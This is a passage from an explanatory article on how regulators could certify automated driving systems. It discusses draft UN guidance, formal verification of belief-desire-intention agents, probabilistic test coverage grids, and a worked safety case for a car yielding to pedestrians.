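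The third step also contains a conflict that a proof cannot settle. Suppose the driver swerves because she has seen a child whom the cameras have missed. The system would classify the swerve as unsafe and might take back some control just when she needs it to avoid the child. Whether the system should defer to her depends on how often drivers swerve for good reasons that the car cannot detect, and that has to be measured in experiments.

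Under the draft guidance, manufacturers should test with people whose skills and behaviour reflect those of the expected users, not only with engineers. The guidance also encourages them to justify the number of participants by calculation. If all 17 participants in a study the size of DeepTake's took over correctly, the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate would still be about 16%. Lowering that limit to 1% would take about 300 participants without a failure.

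### Other people on the road

The requirement closest to courtesy is that the system must not unreasonably disrupt traffic. A British proposal for the guidance clarifies that the car may join a road by a slip road, slow for traffic lights or wait to turn, even if others have to adjust their speed. This is sensible, since a car that never made anyone slow down could hardly enter a busy road. But the proposal contains no number for how much adjustment is reasonable. A manufacturer could apply the 2 m/s² limit to the braking that a merge forces on the driver behind, but would have to defend that limit to the authority.

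The car must also be able to respond to instructions from police and others who manage traffic, for example to pull over or avoid a certain road. The instruction might come from a siren, a written sign or a loudspeaker. The manufacturer may rely partly on a remote operator, or let the officer drive. A model checker could establish that the agent pulls over whenever it believes an officer has told it to, but not that the car recognises an officer's raised hand, which is a perception problem.

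Pedestrians and other drivers have less say in how the car communicates with them. The drafting group listed the car's external signals as future work. Japan has since proposed a lamp that would show when a car is driving itself, citing surveys in four countries in which about 70% of respondents favoured making such cars visibly distinct. The surveys show what people want, but not that they would cross the road more safely.

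Even the definition of a road user was unsettled. The organisation Sentient Futures asked the UN experts to include animals. The experts pointed out that the draft already listed animal behaviour in as much detail as that of pedestrians and cyclists, and some asked whether cars would then have to respond to insects, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft a new United Nations* (2026). They postponed the matter to a later meeting. The definition matters for a proof because a theorem about "all road users" does not cover dogs if the model contains only people and vehicles.

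### A framework with three layers

Michael Fisher, who helped develop the checks on BDI agents, had looked at certification more generally before the UN rules existed. *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2021), by Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues, starts from the observation that authorities certify a machine and license the person who operates it. An autonomous vehicle takes over part of that person's job, so its certification has to cover judgement as well as machinery.

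They divide the system into three layers. The reactions layer contains fast, low-level responses, such as keeping to a lane. The rules layer contains explicit rules, such as traffic law. The principles layer contains broader aims, often prioritised, for situations where the rules conflict or don't determine what to do. Stopping for a pedestrian who is crossing would be a rule, while deciding whether to mount the kerb to avoid a child would call for a principle.

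The division is useful because each layer needs different evidence. Testing and control theory suit the reactions, and model checking suits the rules, which are finite and explicit. Dennis and colleagues showed that a model checker can also confirm that an agent applies its principles in the stated order. The framework is a roadmap for regulators and researchers, with case studies from seven fields, and not a ready procedure for approving cars. It fits BDI agents better than end-to-end networks.

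### Combining test results with a model

An authority also has to judge whether the tests covered enough. The draft guidance suggests looking at the operational environment, the car's abilities, the types of scenario and compliance with traffic rules, but notes that none of these is sufficient alone. Proma, Vázquez and colleagues (2025) offer a more formal method in *Probabilistic Safety Verification for an Autonomous Ground Vehicle*. They list every combination of the relevant conditions in a situation coverage grid and use tests to estimate how likely the vehicle is to move from one situation to another or into an unsafe state. This gives them a probabilistic model, which they check against safety properties from a hazard analysis using a model checker.

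Suppose engineers test whether a car's perception system reports a waiting pedestrian while the car is still at least 25 metres away. They vary only two conditions, light and view, which gives four situations, and run 10,000 independent tests in each.

| Situation | Share of encounters | Late reports in 10,000 tests | Late reports in 10,000 ordinary encounters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day, clear view | 70% | 1 | 0.7 |
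| Day, blocked view | 10% | 5 | 0.5 |
| Night, clear view | 18% | 5 | 0.9 |
| Night, blocked view | 2% | 100 | 2.0 |
| All | 100% | – | 4.1 |

Almost half of the late reports come from a situation that makes up 2% of encounters. The model can also be used to calculate the risk over a whole journey, which reveals differences between trips that an average over all encounters would hide. The probability of at least one late report is about 0.8% on an average trip past 20 pedestrians, but about 18% on a night-time trip down a street full of parked vans, because the car stays in the worst situation from one crossing to the next.

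The numbers are less certain than they look. One late report in 10,000 tests is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true rate of nearly 5 in 10,000, and that rate alone would raise the total from 4.1 to about 6.7. The grid also covers only the conditions someone thought of. If the perception system performs poorly on people in wheelchairs, neither the tests nor the model will show it unless wheelchairs are among those conditions.

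### A safety case for yielding to pedestrians

*Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025) holds that merely collecting the documents that standards prescribe is no longer enough for automated driving. It also notes that a safety argument can use hierarchy and modularity to keep a complex system manageable. In practice, the developer splits a broad claim into smaller ones until each has evidence that could support or refute it.

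A hypothetical car approaches crossings without traffic lights at no more than 8 m/s. The top claim is that it yields to pedestrians at least as reliably as a competent and careful driver. In the earlier crossing example, a comfortable stop from this speed took 20 metres. If the perception system reports the pedestrian at 25 metres, the car has 5 metres to spare, or about 0.6 seconds.

| Sub-claim | Main evidence |
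|---|---|
| "Yielding" means stopping before the crossing for anyone who is crossing or waiting to cross. | Legal review and human study |
| Perception reports these pedestrians at least 25 metres before the crossing. | Simulation and road tests |
| If the agent believes that such a pedestrian is present, it always chooses to yield. | Proof |
| The car starts to brake within 0.6 seconds of the report. | Timing analysis and simulation |
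| From 20 metres, the car stops before the crossing within its limits on braking and jerk. | Proof about the motion, with track tests of the brakes |
| Pedestrians can tell that the car is yielding, and passengers find the stop comfortable. | Human study |
| Careful human drivers fail to yield at least as often at similar crossings. | Observation of drivers on the road |
| The measured rates and the assumptions of the proofs still hold after approval. | Monitoring |

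Adding the failure rates gives an upper limit on the overall rate. Suppose that in 10,000 encounters with a pedestrian, perception reports the pedestrian late in at most 7, the car reacts too slowly in at most 1, and a wet road makes the brakes too weak in at most 1. The car then fails to make a comfortable stop in at most 9 of the 10,000, whether or not the failures are independent. In many of these cases the car would still stop before the crossing by braking harder, so the figure is not a collision rate. The figure also doesn't establish the top claim until someone has measured how often careful drivers fail.

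Because of the proof, the decision itself adds nothing to the 9, apart from any doubt about the verification tool, the compiler and the computer in the car. Testing alone would take about 30,000 error-free encounters to show that wrong decisions are rarer than 1 in 10,000, as in the earlier example of missed pedestrians.

Two sub-claims can also each be correct but fail to fit together. Suppose the agent forms a belief only after three reports in a row, a tenth of a second apart, so that it doesn't brake for a flicker in the data. If the perception tests measure only up to the first report, they miss the next 0.2 seconds, out of the car's 0.6, that pass before the agent forms the belief. The proof about decisions and the test results are both still valid. Only a reviewer who compares what "report" and "believe" mean, or a timing test that covers the whole sequence, will find the problem.

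For an end-to-end network, the sub-claims about perception and decision merge into one, so developers would have to test the whole path from camera to brakes or put a separate checker behind the network. Japan told the UN group in October 2026 that such systems also make it hard to reproduce behaviour and find the cause of an accident, and proposed discussing whether they need their own requirements.

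### The objection from weak specifications

A sceptical approval authority might doubt that the proofs in such a safety case are worth reading. The terms that matter most to people, such as "unreasonable" disruption and "suitably engaged", have no agreed formula, so the manufacturer writes its own and can choose one that its software already satisfies. A proof then makes a weak claim look rigorous. In the pedestrian example, all the remaining failures come from perception, timing and the road surface, which the proof about decisions does not cover. The money spent on proofs might do more good if it were spent on better cameras and more test drives.

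In September 2026, Britain submitted a paper on inconsistencies within Regulation No. 185. Some of the regulation's requirements have no matching assessment provision, and vice versa. If the authority and the manufacturer can disagree about what to assess, proving that a vehicle meets the manufacturer's version of the requirements does little to settle whether it should be approved.

Tests also suffer from weak specifications. A simulation needs a criterion for passing, and "the car eventually stops" is as useless there as in a model checker, because it sets no deadline. Formal verification, however, requires the developer to write the criterion down exactly, so an authority can see that the deadline is missing and reject the criterion. Trying to formalise "suitably engaged" exposed a missing time limit before any tool had run, whereas a vague criterion that a test engineer never wrote down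 might have gone unnoticed for years.

Some requirements about people are also precise enough already. For example, the system must keep control until the handover is complete, and it must stop the car if the driver never responds. These requirements concern the order of events, and events can combine in many rare ways, such as when a driver grabs the wheel just as the time runs out. Model checking is good at finding the combination that a test plan missed. The sceptic's case is much stronger for the careful-driver standard, where most of the difficulty is in choosing the reference.

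Road tests can reveal problems that nobody specified. For example, a safety driver may notice that pedestrians step back from the kerb whenever the car brakes late, even though it stops in time and within its jerk limit. A proof of the existing formulas would not have found this problem. An authority would do well to ask for proofs of the takeover procedure, and to be suspicious of a proof that a car matches a reference driver until the manufacturer has shown that the reference behaves like a careful driver.
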